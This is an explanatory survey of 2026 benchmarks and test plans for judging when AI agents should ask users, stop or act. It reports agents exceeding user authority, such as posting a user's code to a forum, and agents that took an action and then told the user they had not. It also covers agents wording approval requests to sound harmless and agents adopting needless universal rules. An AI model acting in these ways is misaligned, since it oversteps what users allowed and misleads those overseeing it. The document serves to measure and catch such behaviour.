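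In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. They calculated precision, recall and F1 as in Matsnev's tests, but counted gaps instead of incomplete requests. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions gets an F1 of only 14.5%, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

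But a combined score can hide which error an agent makes. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 33.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 29.9%. Claude asked about more of the gaps (34.6%, compared with 23.5%), but a much larger share of its questions was irrelevant (its precision was 26.3%, compared with 56.5%). The score also gives a missing file name the same weight as a missing payment limit. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (2026), which uses the same measures, found that a final round of questions uncovered more gaps but lowered precision. Whether that is an improvement depends on c and L.

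### One task, many users

*PersonaCUABench*, published in October 2026, tests agents on the same tasks requested by different users. It has 74 web tasks and 44 personas, with an expert, an older adult, a young adult and a busy practical user in each of 11 domains. A language model plays the persona, rewrites the task in that person's words and answers the agent's questions. Nine models did each task five times, once for each of four personas and once with the original wording, for a total of 3,330 runs.

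On tasks that involved an action, such as sending a job offer, agents asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review first and in 16% of runs where the user wanted the agent to act. The users who wanted a review had said so in their requests, so the result shows that agents usually follow such an instruction, not that they can infer a limit nobody has stated. The percentages also aren't error rates, because an agent can respect a wish for review by leaving a draft and stopping without asking anything, and a user who wants action may still need to answer a question.

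The agents were much worse at choosing what to ask. Only 24% of their 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Forcing an agent to ask didn't help. When GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, its average task completion for the personas went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be chance, and it took 9.5 more steps per task.

The scoring penalised some good behaviour. In 1,230 runs, an agent scored lower for a persona than for the original wording of the same task. In 11.2% of these, the user had asked for a draft or a review, and the agent had correctly stopped. The automatic checker counted only the finished action as a success, so it marked the stop as a failure. Training an agent on that score would teach it to send drafts the user had asked to see first.

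Asking the simulated users for their opinion only partly solves this. When the agent correctly stopped on an action task, they at first judged the work finished 62% of the time, but only 7% of the time after seeing that nothing on the website had changed. The figure fell because the model playing the user still had the original instruction to complete the action. A test should therefore score each run against what that user asked for.

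### Pairing each stop with an action

An agent that always stops gets full marks on a test made up only of cases where it should hold back. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) prevents this by pairing each such case with one in which the agent should act. The 263 pairs run in 42 simulated environments, and the two cases in a pair differ in only one detail of the request, the data or the tools. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from an approved 2024 document. In the version where it should stop, the official registry gives the year as 2025.

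The agent passes a pair only if it does the work in the version that calls for it and refuses or asks for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always stops. An agent that acts with probability p regardless of the version passes a pair with probability p × (1 − p), which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, and the average was 45.7%. Newer models have since overtaken most of the 17, so the pattern of errors matters more than the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same as Gemini, at 59.4%, but had the opposite weakness. Gemini acted in 90.5% of cases when acting was right and held back in 65.4% when holding back was right, while Claude's rates were 76.5% and 79.0%. On average, the models were no better at holding back when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it called only for a report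 (61.8%), so they weren't allowing for the stakes.

In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have held back), the agent took the action and then told the user it hadn't. A tester who read only the final message would have counted most of these runs as successes. Liu and colleagues caught nearly all of them by also checking the record of tool calls.

The benchmark treats all users alike and gives a refusal as much credit as a good question. A builder could extend it by pairing users instead of cases. The agent would handle the same supplier email once for a user who wants to see every commitment and once for a user who has told the agent to send such emails. An agent that treated both users alike would fail every pair.

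### Acting beyond the user's authority

A user can make a clear request without authorising everything the agent does to fulfil it. Zhang, Li and colleagues at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill tested for this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026). They started with 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. For each case, they wrote down the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions lie outside it. In one case, the user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum, and the agent posts the code there from the user's account.

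The researchers turned the cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the harm and the pressure on the agent. The software doesn't block the unauthorised action, but the agent can always finish the task in a permitted way. A simulated user replies only when the agent contacts it, and refuses anything outside the agreed limits. Four models did every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

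Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made no overall difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Measuring only task success would have missed most of these runs, since 1,209 of the 6,327 completed tasks included an unauthorised action.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the risk when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every task in their test is based on a known failure and includes something that pushes the agent to overstep, such as a vague instruction or a forged policy, and ordinary work contains fewer such traps.

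Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of work. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference, and the researchers want studies with real people before anyone concludes that it did. The test also doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked permission for everything would do very well. A builder should therefore run the test alongside a measure of over-asking.

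### A test plan for a deployed agent

Before releasing a new version of an agent, a builder can replay past decisions. Software restores the files, messages and saved preferences as they stood just before the old version asked or acted, and the new version decides again without access to real accounts. Restoring only the request can change how often the agent asks. In the database tasks that Trinh and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% of them when it saw only the task description. The builder must also leave out anything the agent learned later, such as complaints users made after the original decision.

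A replay shows where the new version behaves differently, but the log contains no user reaction to a question the old version never asked. Someone who knows the user's limits has to judge those cases.

After release, the builder can vary at random whether the agent asks. Agents tend to ask more when a task is difficult, so without random variation it is hard to tell what effect a question had. This variation is acceptable only where a mistake does little harm, can be undone and affects nobody but the user. An occasional random question about a file name meets these conditions, and the agent can also use it to check its estimates of q. For emails, the only random change should be to show the user a few that the agent would otherwise have sent without asking. The builder should exclude actions that always need approval from the experiment.

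The builder also needs to review a sample of the actions the agent took without asking. Suppose there were 10,000 last month, including 200 emails. A random sample of 100 would contain only about two emails, so it is better to draw 50 emails and 50 other actions at random. If the agent should have asked before sending five of the 50 emails, the estimate for the month is 20 missed questions about emails. Finding no missed questions among the other 50 actions would prove little, because the true rate for such actions could still be almost 6%, or about 570 actions that month.

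Reviewers should work from the record of tool calls, because an agent's own summary may be wrong. In *PersonaCUABench*, the final message didn't match the outcome in 26% of the action runs that lost points. Reviewers should also judge each email before learning how it turned out, to limit outcome bias. Users know best what they would have wanted to see, but each user should get only a few cases, because many of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study had given up reading records of what their agents did. Adding some invented cases with known errors shows how much the reviewers miss.

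Finally, the builder should follow the same users for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 people who regularly review code written by AI agents, and found that approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. A snapshot of current users can't reliably show such changes, because the average also improves when unhappy people leave. The results should therefore include users who leave and what happened in their last sessions. *TRACE* (2026) lists signs that software can look for in those sessions, including rephrased requests, abandoned sessions and abrupt changes of subject.

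### Signs of failure

| Failure | How it shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Growing silence | Approvals rise while edits, comments and complaints fall | See whether independent reviewers also find fewer errors |
| One incident becomes a universal rule | After a single complaint, the agent's behaviour changes for unrelated actions | Compare the saved preference with the user's words |
| Questions worded to win approval | Users approve more requests, including bad ones | Show the same action with the agent's wording and with a plain description |

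Users can object less over time because the agent has improved. In Yu and colleagues' data, comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, and those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Over the same months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. Yu and colleagues think reviewers were probably paying less attention, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. A builder can measure an agent's improvement by reviewing a sample of its actions. If users edit fewer drafts but the drafts contain as many errors as before, users are reading them less carefully.

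It is easy to miss that an agent has learned a universal rule, because such a rule improves one of the two error rates. After the quarrel about the supplier, an agent might also begin to ask about meeting reminders, acknowledgements and file names. Its missed-question rate would drop to zero, and the mistake would appear only in the needless-question rate for each kind of action. The agents in MemPABench made a similar mistake when they applied a preference from personal life to work.

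Rewarding an agent for approvals can teach it to make its requests sound harmless. "Send the supplier a quick confirmation?" will probably get more approvals than "Accept a two-week delay?", although both describe the same email. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) warns that a model can write a calm explanation for a dangerous command, and recommends that the surrounding software show its own reason for the request before the agent's explanation.

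*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment that a builder could adapt to test the agent's wording. In it, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about whether to approve unsafe and legitimate actions, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces arranged the same facts differently, so the facts themselves can't explain any difference in approvals between those two. For the supplier email, the builder could use mock drafts that the software can't send, and show half of the participants the agent's wording and the other half a plain statement of the consequences. If the participants who see the agent's wording approve more of the bad drafts, the builder should replace that wording.
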